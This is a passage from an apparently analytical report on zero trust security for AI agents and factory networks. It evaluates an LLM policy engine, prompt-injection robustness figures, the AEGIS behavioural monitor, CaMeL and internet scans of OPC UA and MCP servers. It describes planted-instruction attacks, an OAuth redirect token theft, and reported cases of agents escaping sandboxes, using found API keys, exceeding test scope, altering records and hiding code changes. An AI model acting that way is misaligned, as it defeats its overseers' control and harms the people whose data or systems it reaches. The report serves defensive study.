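The tests so far concern single pieces of evidence, but *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete policy engine in which AI agents make the decisions. The test simulated a battlefield network shared by two nations, a headquarters and a partner force, where drones, ground sensors and command systems request data from one another.

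A coordinating agent receives each request and consults some or all of three "core" agents, which check identity, certificates and threats. Any of them can veto the request. If none does, the coordinator consults supporting agents, which look at matters such as the device's condition, data policy and activity logs. Each agent looks up the most relevant rules in its own collection, then returns a trust score *s* and its confidence in that score, *c*, both between 0 and 1. The engine calculates a weighted mean:

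T = Σ(c × s) / Σc

The engine approves the request if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network. In one example, a drone asks to write to a classified network with a threshold of 0.85. All four agents consulted give it a score of 1.0, so T is 1.0 and the drone gets access. The engine is then meant to recheck the session every ten minutes.

The vetoes prevent a good total from getting a stolen identity approved, but a bad device can still pass because its low score is averaged with the others. Suppose three agents score a request at 1.0, with confidence of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70, and the agent that checks the device scores it at 0.30. If that agent's confidence is 0.95, T is 0.81 and the engine refuses the request. If its confidence is 0.40, T rises to 0.91 and the engine approves it. Lower confidence in a bad device score therefore makes approval more likely, and the confidence figure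 is a language model's estimate.

Roy and colleagues tested the engine on 160 synthetic requests. The 80 good ones all had valid certificates, up-to-date software and no warning signs. Of the 80 bad ones, half had identity or device anomalies, and half came from devices in poor condition, with faults such as missing patches or failed authentication. They also wrote the same policies as plain if-then rules for comparison.

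| | Language-model engine | Plain rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests approved | 3 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Good requests denied | 5 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 100% |
| Time for one request | 46 to 134 seconds | 0.0007 seconds |

These results imply 77 correct denials and 75 correct approvals. The paper's figure shows these numbers swapped, which would mean 78 bad requests and 82 good ones instead of 80 of each.

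The engine took 46 seconds when a core agent vetoed the request and 134 seconds when it also consulted the supporting agents. When Roy and colleagues sent it 50 identical requests at once, it took 82 minutes to answer them all. They ran every agent on one copy of a language model, without a graphics processor, and expect better hardware to make the engine much faster. If it became 1,000 times faster, a full check would take 0.13 seconds, which would be fast enough for an agent ordering a bearing but still almost 200 times slower than the rules.

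The rules' perfect score is limited evidence of their ability because the bad requests broke the written policies in obvious ways. In the paper's sample request, a drone uses a cloned certificate, and the request reaches the engine already labelled "CREDENTIAL_CLONING_SUSPECTED". The gateway had also reported the duplicate certificate. The language model only had to read the warning, so the test shows little about whether it could detect a clone itself.

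Roy and colleagues accept that the rules were faster and more accurate here. They still argue for language models, saying that agents can make decisions without an administrator writing a rule for every case, explain those decisions to operators, assess unfamiliar threats and adopt a new policy as soon as someone adds it to their collection of rules.

The experiment did show the agents making and carrying out decisions without human help, though the rules also produced decisions without it. The agents recorded their reasons, but the paper reports no test of whether operators found those reasons accurate or useful. The existing rules caught every bad request among the 160, so those requests can't show whether the agents have an advantage against new threats. The conclusion mentions a case in which changing a policy changed the decision, but gives no data. In a separate test of the agents'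 ability to find the right rule, that rule ranked first for six of seven queries and second for the other. But there were only seven rules to search, and each query described one of them.

Roy and colleagues also didn't test whether the policy engine can be tricked, or whether it gives the same answer when it judges the same request twice. The engine's agents read details of the request as part of their instructions, so planted text might hijack the engine as well as the agent making the request. Roy and colleagues argue that one compromised agent in the engine can block access but can't grant it alone. That protection is weaker when all the engine's agents use the same model, since text that misleads one may mislead the others.

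The false denials would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one request in 10,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, the engine would deny about 625 good requests out of every 10,000, and usually the bad one too. Only about one denial in 650 would be correct. For now, it probably makes more sense to let rules decide the clear cases and use a language model to explain the decisions afterwards.

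### What a field trial would need

None of these studies let a detector control access at a working factory or on a public road. The radio and traffic studies used real devices, but in laboratories and test networks. The vehicle messages and battlefield requests were synthetic, so the detectors were tested only on attacks the researchers had thought to include. Some of the radio and vehicle studies included an attacker who adapts, and the results changed so much that scores against fixed attacks are a poor guide to how well a detector would work against a determined attacker.

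A trial would also have to be much larger. If an engine handles 80 good requests without denying any, its true rate of false denials could still be as high as about 4 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 good requests without a false denial. These would need to come from many machines, on different days and after firmware updates, because a fast AI agent could send 30,000 nearly identical requests in 15 minutes.

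The factory could safely collect data on a new engine by letting it score real requests for several months while the old rules still made the decisions. Measuring how many attacks the engine catches is harder, because real attacks are rare and some go unnoticed. The factory would have to hire people to attack its machines, tell them when the engine had caught them, and let them try again.

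## Tests of AI agents that hold valid credentials

Most of the detectors described so far look for machines that are faulty or aren't what they claim to be. A hijacked purchasing agent is neither, and its certificate, token and server are all in order, so it can pass every check and still order forty bearings. The agent is misusing legitimate access, while zero trust mainly stops people and programs from using access they shouldn't have.

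Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Attestation is All You Need*, on a supercomputer that many research groups share. An agent that analyses genetic data for one project runs under its user's log-in, so it can open the files of every other project the user works on. It also needs an encrypted connection to the company that runs its language model. A hijacked agent can hide stolen data in what looks like an ordinary request to the model. The network's filters can't read the request, and blocking the connection would disable the agent.

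### How often planted text works

Hijacking an agent has become much harder. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gave agents 97 everyday tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, and hid hostile instructions in the data. Its original results are for models that few companies still use.

More recent figures come from system cards, the documents in which laboratories report a new model's abilities and risks. *Prompt Injection Robustness* and *Section 8*, two pages of an independent summary of one such card, compare Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the security company Gray Swan, working with the UK AI Security Institute, tried attacks in 19 scenarios. The other tests covered agents that operate a computer or a web browser.

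| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's scenarios, one attempt | About 18% | 0.1% |
| Operating a computer, one attempt | 17.8% | 0.43% |
| Browser environments breached | 80.41% | 0.68% |

Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Given 100 attempts in Gray Swan's test, they succeeded at least once 4.8 per cent of the time against Mythos Preview, or 6.1 per cent when the model used extended thinking. *Prompt Injection Robustness* calls this "near-zero", which understates a rate of about one in 20. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance, about 10 per cent of attackers would succeed within 100 tries. The measured figures are lower, perhaps because no attempt works in some scenarios.

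An attacker can also try many agents at once. If a line in a popular parts catalogue hijacks one in 1,000 agents that read it, it will hijack about ten out of 10,000, and all ten may hold valid credentials. The browser result is based on a single breach in 148 environments, so the true rate for attacks of that kind could be above 3 per cent. No browser attack succeeded when extra safeguards were switched on.

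Later models seem to have kept most of this improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection test. But without Anthropic's product safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An agent that resists injected instructions may therefore still carry out malicious requests from an employee who is authorized to use it.

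These figures are all for Claude models, and a factory would need results for its own agent with its own tools. Security also depends on the product built around the model. VentureBeat describes a test of Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with files in a user's folder. The security firm PromptArmor planted a file with hidden instructions in the folder, and the agent sent private data out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The data went through Anthropic's web address, which the sandbox had to allow. The attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

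An agent may also obey the wrong person without any hidden text. *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies in which researchers stress-tested agents, sometimes by impersonating people. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners and gave them access they shouldn't have had. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the case studies show that this can happen but not how often. The purchasing agent could face the same test if a haulier's driver asked it to change a delivery address.

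### Overstepping without an attacker

Suppose the ordering system refuses a request because the agent's token doesn't cover the supplier. The agent then finds an engineer's API key in a shared folder and uses it to place the order. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the supplier sees a valid key.

Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure whether AI agents escape their sandboxes. It gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 26 of these environments, including virtual machines and containers, which keep a program separate from the rest of a computer.

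Faisal reports that newer Claude models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, reports that the latest models misused what they found at a rate of 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, across more than 1,700 scenarios.

Misuse therefore fell by more than 90 per cent. Only approved organisations can use the Mythos models, but anyone can use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards.

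Reaching outside the sandbox is already a problem for zero trust, though the lower rate of misuse is reassuring. An agent that opens a file it has no permission to read has broken the rule of least privilege, even if it does nothing with the contents. The 30 per cent rate in Siren doesn't mean that an agent will leave its sandbox in 30 per cent of ordinary jobs, because the scenarios are designed to elicit this behaviour. A model that identifies a situation as a likely test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use.

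In an earlier test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does as standard, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Because of these conditions, the rate is a poor guide to how often an office agent would exceed its scope, but the test shows why instructions alone aren't enough to limit an agent.

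Mythos 5 had this record even though it also had the best injection result of its time, so a buyer who checked only its resistance to planted text would have missed the problem. A later model, Mythos 5.1, used a flaw in a testing partner's sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that episode low severity.

In other case studies, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. A policy engine that relies on an agent's account of its work could miss all of these, so the engine's evidence has to come from software the agent can't change.

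Tying tokens to protected keys would help, since an agent couldn't use a token that it had merely found. It also helps to tell the agent the sandbox's limits and the rules, and to give it a way to report a weakness. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures like these cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) gives a range of 68 to 96 per cent for the reduction from explicit guardrails. Those reductions would lower a starting rate of 32 per cent to between about 1 and 10 per cent.

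### Watching what the agent does

Li and colleagues built AEGIS on the assumption that some hijackings will succeed. The system checks whether an agent's behaviour still fits its task, which they call behavioural attestation. Ordinary attestation can show that an agent is running the approved software, but it can't reveal the hijacking because a hijacked agent runs the same software.

AEGIS starts with a profile of what the task requires. The genetics agent's profile might let it read one project's folder, run two named tools, connect only to its language model and send a limited amount of data. A profile can also limit running time and memory, and control whether the agent may exchange data with other agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

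While the agent works, a monitor on the same computer records six kinds of system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system. These calls open, read and write files, connect to other machines, send data and start programs. The monitor runs inside the operating system's core, so it doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

Every second, the monitor sends a signed bundle of evidence to a central verifier. The bundle contains a list of the files the agent has opened, the amount of data it has moved, and a hash of the running program's state. The verifier also issues random challenges so that the monitor can't delay a report unnoticed. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile and looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing to a file that another soon reads. This can reveal two hijacked agents passing data to each other when neither looks suspicious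 alone.

AEGIS bases its response on how serious the violation is. It slows the agent down for a minor violation, removes its access to shared files for a moderate one, and pauses its job for a severe one. After a critical violation, AEGIS ends the job and revokes the credentials. Under Ericsson's telephone-network rules, a trusted tool would be monitored for a day before being restricted, whereas AEGIS can go straight to its strongest response.

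### Four attacks and 42 honest actions

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each on a server with 256 processor cores. AEGIS caught all of them.

| Attack | Rules that the agent broke | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in shared scientific data | Forbidden folder, unapproved destination | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | Unapproved destination | 50 bytes |
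| Instructions returned by a compromised tool | Sensitive file, limits on sending data | 519 bytes |
| Two agents passing data between them | Forbidden folder, suspicious sharing | 503 bytes |

These amounts are small, but a 256-bit secret key is only 32 bytes. AEGIS would have stopped the theft of a large data set in every case, but it might have acted too late to protect a key.

The median delay before detection was about 500 milliseconds for each attack. This mostly reflects the set-up, since the attacks began halfway through a one-second interval and the verifier raised the alarm when the next bundle arrived. An attack that began just after a bundle would have had almost the full second. Checking more often shortens the delay and takes more processor time:

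| Interval | Median delay | Calls in that time at ten a second | Processor time for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 50 ms | Fewer than 1 | 0.439% |
| 1 s | 500 ms | 5 | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5 s | 50 | 0.0039% |

The monitor also adds overhead. In a stress test, opening files took 24 per cent longer and reading them 28 per cent longer. In a simulation of normal mixed work, total overhead was 1.1 per cent with 10 agents and 4.0 per cent with 500.

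Li and colleagues also replayed recorded versions of the attacks to compare AEGIS with other defences. A filter for sensitive data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks. Software that compared each agent's actions with its normal behaviour caught none, which is a bad result for the kind of behaviour score many policy engines would use. However, Li and colleagues built that software themselves, and a commercial product with months of records might do better. The attacks also stayed close to the agents' usual work, so a score based on unusual behaviour had little to detect.

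In the replays, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when Li and colleagues removed any one of its four specialised checks, and all four when they left only basic rules about folders. One of the checks, which looks for known patterns of malicious instructions, is off by default, so the default version caught three of the four attacks. Attackers can avoid that check by disguising the wording of an instruction. Disguising a connection to a forbidden address is much harder, so Li and colleagues rely mainly on limits to what agents may do.

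None of the 42 honest actions set off a false alarm. The false-alarm rate could still be up to about 7 per cent, because at that rate 42 honest actions would produce no alarms about one time in 20. The actions also came from only six jobs. If false alarms cluster in unusual jobs, it is better to count jobs than actions, and up to about 39 per cent of jobs could set one off. Li and colleagues included some awkward cases, such as an agent that sent almost as much data as its limit allowed. But they wrote both the jobs and the limits, whereas real users will ask for things that nobody planned for.

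### Who writes the limits

AEGIS offers three ways to write a profile. The user can list the limits directly, an administrator can supply a template for a common type of job, or a language model can infer the limits from the task description. Li and colleagues advise that a person review the result when security is important.

An agent's limits can come from its user, a template or a language model, and each source has drawbacks. A scientist who wants an agent to finish overnight has little reason to write strict limits, and may allow access to a whole disk because listing folders is tedious. A template has to cover every job of its type, so it will be too broad for most of them. A language model can tailor the limits to the task, but it may misunderstand the task. If the task description includes text pasted from an outside source, instructions planted in that text could influence the limits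 before the agent starts.

AEGIS accepts any action that a profile allows, no matter who prompted it. Li and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method. For example, if a profile let the genetics agent read all of its user's projects, AEGIS would treat the theft of another project's data as normal work. DelegateGuard had the same weakness when its original permissions were slightly too broad.

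If limits are too tight, an agent that needs an unexpected reference file may lose access to shared storage halfway through a long calculation. If this happens often, the user will probably ask for a looser profile, and the administrator may agree just to stop the complaints. It would be safer to add only the missing file to the profile, after someone has checked why the agent needs it.

Even a well-written profile may not cover the action that matters. An order for forty bearings and an order for one are encrypted messages of almost the same size. AEGIS could detect that the purchasing agent had contacted an approved supplier, but not how many bearings it had ordered, because the system calls it monitors don't include the quantity. It would be much more useful against an agent that copied the factory's design files. Li and colleagues also assume that the operating system's core and the job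 scheduler are sound, and that the site controls how jobs start. A supplier can't make those assumptions about a customer's agent.

### Checking each action first

The ordering system can check the number of bearings before it accepts the order. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a general design for this kind of check. Every request names who is acting, the action, the resource and the context. A policy engine separate from the language model then applies written rules:

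Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, Π is the set of policies, d is the decision and Γ is the set of obligations attached to d. An order for one bearing might be approved and recorded in the log. An order for forty might also be approved, but only with an obligation to get the manager's agreement first. The same policy can apply to agents from different companies because it doesn't depend on how an agent reasons.

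Anthropic has tested a check of this type, called auto mode, which examines agents' actions before they run. Cross reports that it blocked 96 to 100 per cent of misuse cases in replays of recorded behaviour. The figure may be lower in live use, where an agent can look for another route after a refusal. The result also means little without the share of harmless actions auto mode would have stopped, because a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent.

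*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two language models to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads outside text, such as a catalogue page, and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every action.

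In the factory, the first model would write the steps "find the bearing, check the price, order one" before either model had read the catalogue. A line planted in the catalogue telling the agent to order forty couldn't add a step or change the quantity, because the quantity came from the manager. It could still supply a false price or the wrong part number, so the rules have to cover those values. The design also works poorly when the outside text should determine what to do next. For example, an agent told to "deal with whatever the supplier asks for" can't write its whole program in advance.

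CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no defence. The difference is about one in 12 of the tasks the undefended agent could do, measured with models from 2025. AEGIS doesn't restrict how an agent plans, so it should interfere less with legitimate work if its limits are right, but it acts only after the agent has broken a rule. A delay of half a second is short when the danger is the loss of a terabyte of research data, but an agent could place an order or send a robot a command in that time.

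The lost tasks are probably worth accepting for the purchasing agent. If it fails to order a bearing, the manager can place the order by hand in a few minutes, whereas forty unwanted bearings at $60 each would cost $2,400. Hijacking an agent that only sorts delivery notes would do much less harm, and failing one job in 12 might make that agent not worth using.

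## Scans, audits and surveys of systems in use

Internet scans give the most direct evidence of how organisations set up their machines. Scanning software contacts millions of public addresses, notes which ones answer in a particular protocol, and records what each offers to an unknown client. A machine that gives such a client access without any check clearly does not follow zero trust. Researchers have found many such machines, among both factory equipment and the servers that provide tools to AI agents. Public comments and surveys cover systems that scans can't reach, but they record what people believe or want their customers to believe.

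### Factory equipment open to strangers

OPC UA is a protocol that lets industrial machines from different manufacturers exchange readings and commands. It dates from 2008 and has built-in authentication and encryption, which older industrial protocols such as Modbus lack. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security judged the design secure, but the owner has to choose the settings, and some of them turn the protection off.

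Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020), in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, scanned OPC UA's default port on every IPv4 address once a week from 9 February to 30 August 2020. Their last scan found 1,114 servers that offered data or functions, many of them on equipment from well-known manufacturers.

| Finding on 30 August 2020 | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No signing or encryption available | 270 | 24% |
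| Only outdated cryptography available | 280 | 25% |
| Current cryptography required | 16 | 1.4% |
| Researchers got in without logging in | 493 | 44% |
| At least one security fault | | 92% |

The 92 per cent figure combines faults of very different seriousness. Some servers had a certificate made with an outdated hash function, which takes real effort to exploit. The 44 per cent that allowed anonymous access are more worrying, because anyone could use them without effort. They include 71 servers that required a secure connection but did not restrict who could connect.

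Dahlmanns and colleagues classified 295 of the 493 open servers as production systems and 42 as tests, and couldn't classify the rest. On a third of the open servers, a stranger could change more than a tenth of the stored values, such as one named "rSetFillLevel". On 61 per cent, a stranger could run most of the available functions. The researchers didn't change any values or run any functions, so they don't know what would have happened. None of the function names suggested that running it would directly move a machine.

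They also found one certificate on 385 machines in 24 separately run networks. It came from a manufacturer of industrial control systems, and distributors had apparently copied it from one installation to the next. Anybody who extracts the private key from a single device can impersonate the other 384, and revoking the certificate cuts off all of them. (The researchers couldn't check that every machine held the matching key, but the protocol needs it to work.)

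The researchers told the manufacturer in April 2020. It replied that distributors or operators had not read or understood the manual, and in early June it sent security information to its customers. Three months later, the affected machines looked the same. Between February and August, the number of this manufacturer's devices with shared certificates grew from 263 to 387.

The overall share of servers with a fault stayed between 91 and 94 per cent throughout the seven months. The researchers saw owners replace certificates in 84 cases. Only seven of these replacements adopted a current hash function, and one went from a current function back to an outdated one.

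These results are now six years old. *Unconsidered Installations* (2024) extended the search for connected devices, including OPC UA equipment, to the newer IPv6 addresses. About 38 per cent of exposed industrial control systems are in North America, according to a Cybersecurity Dive article on a preview of 2026 data from Censys, a company that scans the internet. That figure doesn't show how well the systems are configured. Some owners have presumably tightened their settings since 2020, but industrial controllers stay in service for decades, and the older ones may well still have their original settings.

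### Servers that give AI agents their tools

Many AI agents reach their tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, and in 2025 companies began counting the servers exposed to the internet. Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* (2025) reports that the security firm Knostic found 1,862. In December SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that another firm, Bitsight, had found roughly 1,000 with no authorisation controls.

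The counts for 2026 are much larger. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* gives 12,520 services on 28 April and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Censys had started scanning for them on 24 April, so most of the rise probably came from finding services that were already online.

Censys sorted the services by the names of their tools. It found 687 that offered control of a computer, 74 for connected devices and smart homes, and nine for processing payments. About 90 tools had names such as "run_command" or "shell_exec". Censys read the lists of tools but didn't try them, so some may do nothing. Censys thinks one server, which appeared to publish a company's production settings and API keys, was most likely a honeypot, a fake system set up to attract attackers.

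Four sets of measurements, one of them from Censys, differ widely on how many of these servers require a credential. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for connected devices in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew on eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and scanning companies. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, sampled two public registries and dates the measurements to June 2025.

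| How the researchers found the servers | Servers | What counts as open | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-wide scan, April 2026 | 12,520 | Lists at least one tool to a stranger | 91% |
| Two search engines | 7,973 | Exposes tools without authentication | 41% |
| Eleven sources, 21 July 2026 | 464 | Lets a stranger call tools | 23% |
| Two registries | 76 | Lists tools to a stranger | 9% |

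Much of the difference comes from which servers each total includes. Censys records how servers respond to anonymous requests, so a server that rejects them presumably never enters its total, and an open share near 100 per cent is almost automatic. Most of Sohail's sample came from a registry whose hosting platform requires a log-in for every server. The definition of "open" also matters, because a server may show its list of tools to anyone but require a key to use them.

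The 41 per cent figure is probably the most useful of the four, because Zhou and colleagues counted both open and protected servers in a large group. Of the servers, 29 per cent relied on a fixed key and 30 per cent on OAuth. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand and found only one that wasn't a real MCP server.

Padilla's headline figure is that 91.8 per cent of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. Some of these servers still required another form of authentication, such as an API key or another fixed token. In the cases Padilla documented for disclosure, however, fixed tokens were often predictable or empty.

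Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which let any caller read more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and mistakenly left it without authentication.

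### Flaws behind a log-in

Servers that use OAuth can still give a token to the wrong party. Many let an agent's software register itself with the authorisation server, so nobody has to approve each new program by hand. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that allow this, and every one had at least one confirmed flaw.

At 114 of the 119 servers, a stranger could register a program and choose any web address to receive the result of a log-in. Suppose the bearings supplier runs such a server. An attacker registers a fake purchasing tool with an address the attacker controls, then emails the maintenance manager a link to the supplier's genuine log-in page. The manager logs in and approves the request, and the server sends a one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. From then on, a policy engine would receive a valid token that a real customer had approved. At 72 of the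 119 servers, the approval page didn't display the address, so the manager would have had little chance of noticing the attack.

The 119 servers are about 5 per cent of the 2,428 that used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that let strangers register, and they left out 316 because of strict company access controls. Those 316 may well be safer, so the finding that every tested server had a flaw may not apply to them. The researchers stopped before taking over any real account. They recommend that servers restrict the addresses they accept and move to MCP's newer method of identifying an agent's software by its web address.

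Padilla sent test inputs to the tools instead of only reading tool lists, and this led to 68 vulnerability reports. One tool that fetches web pages seems to have tried, when asked, to reach an internal address that machines at its cloud provider use to obtain their own credentials. The evidence is that the tool took 11.9 seconds to answer, while a comparable request took 0.3 seconds. An outsider who could read the reply from that address might get a genuine workload identity without breaking any cryptography.

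### Defaults and changes

Sohail's small sample suggests that the choice of host strongly affects whether a server requires authentication. Of 56 reachable servers on one commercial platform, Smithery, 53 required authentication, three failed to connect properly and none was open. Of 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required authentication and seven were open. Smithery puts OAuth in front of every server it hosts, so developers there don't have to add authentication themselves. Careful developers may also be more likely to choose such a platform, as Sohail acknowledges, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

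The same log-in prevents outsiders from inspecting the tools. An MCP server describes each tool in ordinary language, and the agent reads the description, so a dishonest operator can plant an instruction in it. Outside scanners found nothing wrong in the descriptions on the seven open servers, but they could not read those on the 63 that required a log-in. Sohail suggests that a transparency log, a public record that outsiders can check, might allow inspection without removing the log-in.

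A server may also change after a company has inspected it and connected its agents. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry in August 2026, found that 41 per cent of servers had more than one published version. The registry's oldest version record was only eleven months old. An approval that names the server but not the version would also cover a later release in which somebody had altered the tools, though presumably most new versions are harmless and many fix faults. Factories face a milder form of this problem with firmware, which changes far less often.

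Some servers don't last long enough to be audited. Padilla confirmed 464 servers on 21 July 2026, and three days later 193 of them no longer answered. Some of this may be measurement noise, because the number of confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464 in the three days before 21 July. But even if only half of the 193 had really gone, a monthly audit would miss many servers. An agent that keeps a list of trusted addresses also needs to drop the dead ones before someone else acquires them.

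### What a scan misses

A factory that followed NIST's advice would keep its press controller and maintenance database off the public internet, behind a gateway that ignored connection requests from unknown sources. An internet scan would detect little or nothing there. The finding that 44 per cent of OPC UA servers were open to anyone therefore covers only exposed servers, and is probably a poor estimate for the far larger number on private networks. Those could be more secure, because their owners were careful enough to isolate them, or less secure, because their owners rely on the isolation.

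Zhou and colleagues similarly note that their search may miss servers behind firewalls or behind content delivery networks, the services that large websites use to handle their traffic. Well-funded companies are more likely to use both.

Scans also stop at the first check. They can show that a server requires a token, but not how long the token lasts, what it permits, or whether anyone would notice if its holder began to behave strangely. Continuous authentication and risk scoring happen after that check, so researchers need permission to measure them from inside the system.

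### NIST's 19 demonstrations

NIST's June 2025 practice guide describes zero trust systems from the inside, but these systems were built as demonstrations. NIST worked with 24 collaborators, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Cisco, IBM and Okta, to build 19 example architectures from products already on sale. The guide covers common use cases and gives enough technical detail for an organisation to copy a build.

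The demonstration is good evidence that the parts can work together, which was in doubt in 2020, when Rose and colleagues judged the products on the market too immature for wide use. An ordinary company should expect a harder time, because the collaborators volunteered their products in answer to a public notice and their engineers helped to install them. The demonstration is much weaker evidence about security, since it had no comparison group. To learn whether zero trust reduces break-ins, researchers would need to attack the same organisation before and after the change, or compare the records of many similar organisations over several years.

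The examples focus on staff and partners, so a factory could reuse much of the design for a manager's laptop but less of it for a bearing sensor.

### What specialists told NIST

NIST has asked the public about AI agents twice. The NCCoE, which runs the agent identity project, has released a summary of the responses to its concept paper and now takes comments continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, gives NIST's overview of the replies to a separate request about the security of agents in general.

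The Technology Policy Institute's digest, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), describes a large group of filers, including Okta, Cloudflare, Twilio and the OpenID Foundation, that want each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Ericsson's filing treats agents as "new insiders" under zero trust.

Many of these organisations would profit if NIST agreed with them. Okta sells identity software. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposes a naming service for agents based on domain names. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) introduces the company as a builder of digital identity infrastructure and recommends that access policies become signed documents that different systems can verify. Pindrop, a security company, wants identity checks to consider context as well as fixed credentials. The proposals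 may all be sound, but the number of companies supporting them would mostly reflect how many sell such products.

In their filings, Perplexity, which makes AI products, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and two security vendors say that agents need at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, working by fixed rules. This argument deserves more weight than others in the filings because AI developers have no obvious commercial reason to tell the government that their models can't be relied on to refuse. Policy researchers supported the point by citing attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90 per cent of the time. The newest models resist planted text far better than that, but the tests of Claude models showed that a patient attacker still gets through sometimes.

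### Five weak habits

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article of 27 August 2026, draws on the comments about agent identity and on conversations with people in the field. It describes five practices that it considers weak:

1. People give agents their own passwords and keys, so nobody can later tell which of them acted.
2. Developers equip agents with API keys and tokens that last a long time, and leave them in configuration files and logs.
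3. Organisations grant agents broader access than the work needs.
4. Users run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts, with everything those accounts can reach.
5. Designers rely too heavily on asking a person to approve each step.

The article lists specialists' concerns but doesn't count how often each practice occurs. Scans support the second item to some extent, since 29 per cent of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found used fixed keys. Scans can't test the fourth, because an agent on an employee's laptop doesn't respond to requests from the public internet.

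The fifth item is a drawback of the common instinct to require human approval wherever an agent might do harm. An agent that asks too often trains its user to approve requests just to make them stop. NIST compares this to attacks in which a thief who has a password sends log-in requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve". If the purchasing agent asked the maintenance manager to confirm every page it opened, the request to order forty bearings would be the sixtieth that morning. The article mentions "flight plans" as one remedy, in which a person approves a whole course of action in advance. MCP also lets a server ask the user for information during a task, and NIST warns that someone could misuse this to collect passwords.

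Its remedies for the other habits are mostly existing standards, such as SPIFFE identities, narrow OAuth tokens and proof that the holder of a token has the matching key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. This advice is practical now for company systems, but less so for shops and banks that deal with consumers' agents, because a business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself and may not be able to tell it from the customer. NIST concludes that the secure option will also have to be the easy one, which agrees with Sohail's finding about hosting platforms.

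One reader objected in a comment on the article that an agent can drift from what its user intended even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. This can happen when an attacker hijacks an authorised agent, or when the agent oversteps with no attacker involved. None of the five corrections would reliably stop either, but they would limit what the agent could reach.

### Counting machine identities

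Vendors of identity software also publish surveys, in which they often report the number of machine identities per human identity. The ratios vary greatly, partly because there is no agreed definition of a machine identity.

The ratio of machine identities to people depends on what a survey counts. In a hypothetical factory with 200 employees, counting only its 50 service accounts gives one machine identity for every four people. Adding 1,000 sensors with certificates raises the ratio to about five per person. If the factory also runs 100 programs under SPIRE, and each receives a new certificate every hour, counting every certificate they receive in a year gives 876,000, or more than 4,000 per employee. The highest ratio is about 17,000 times the lowest.

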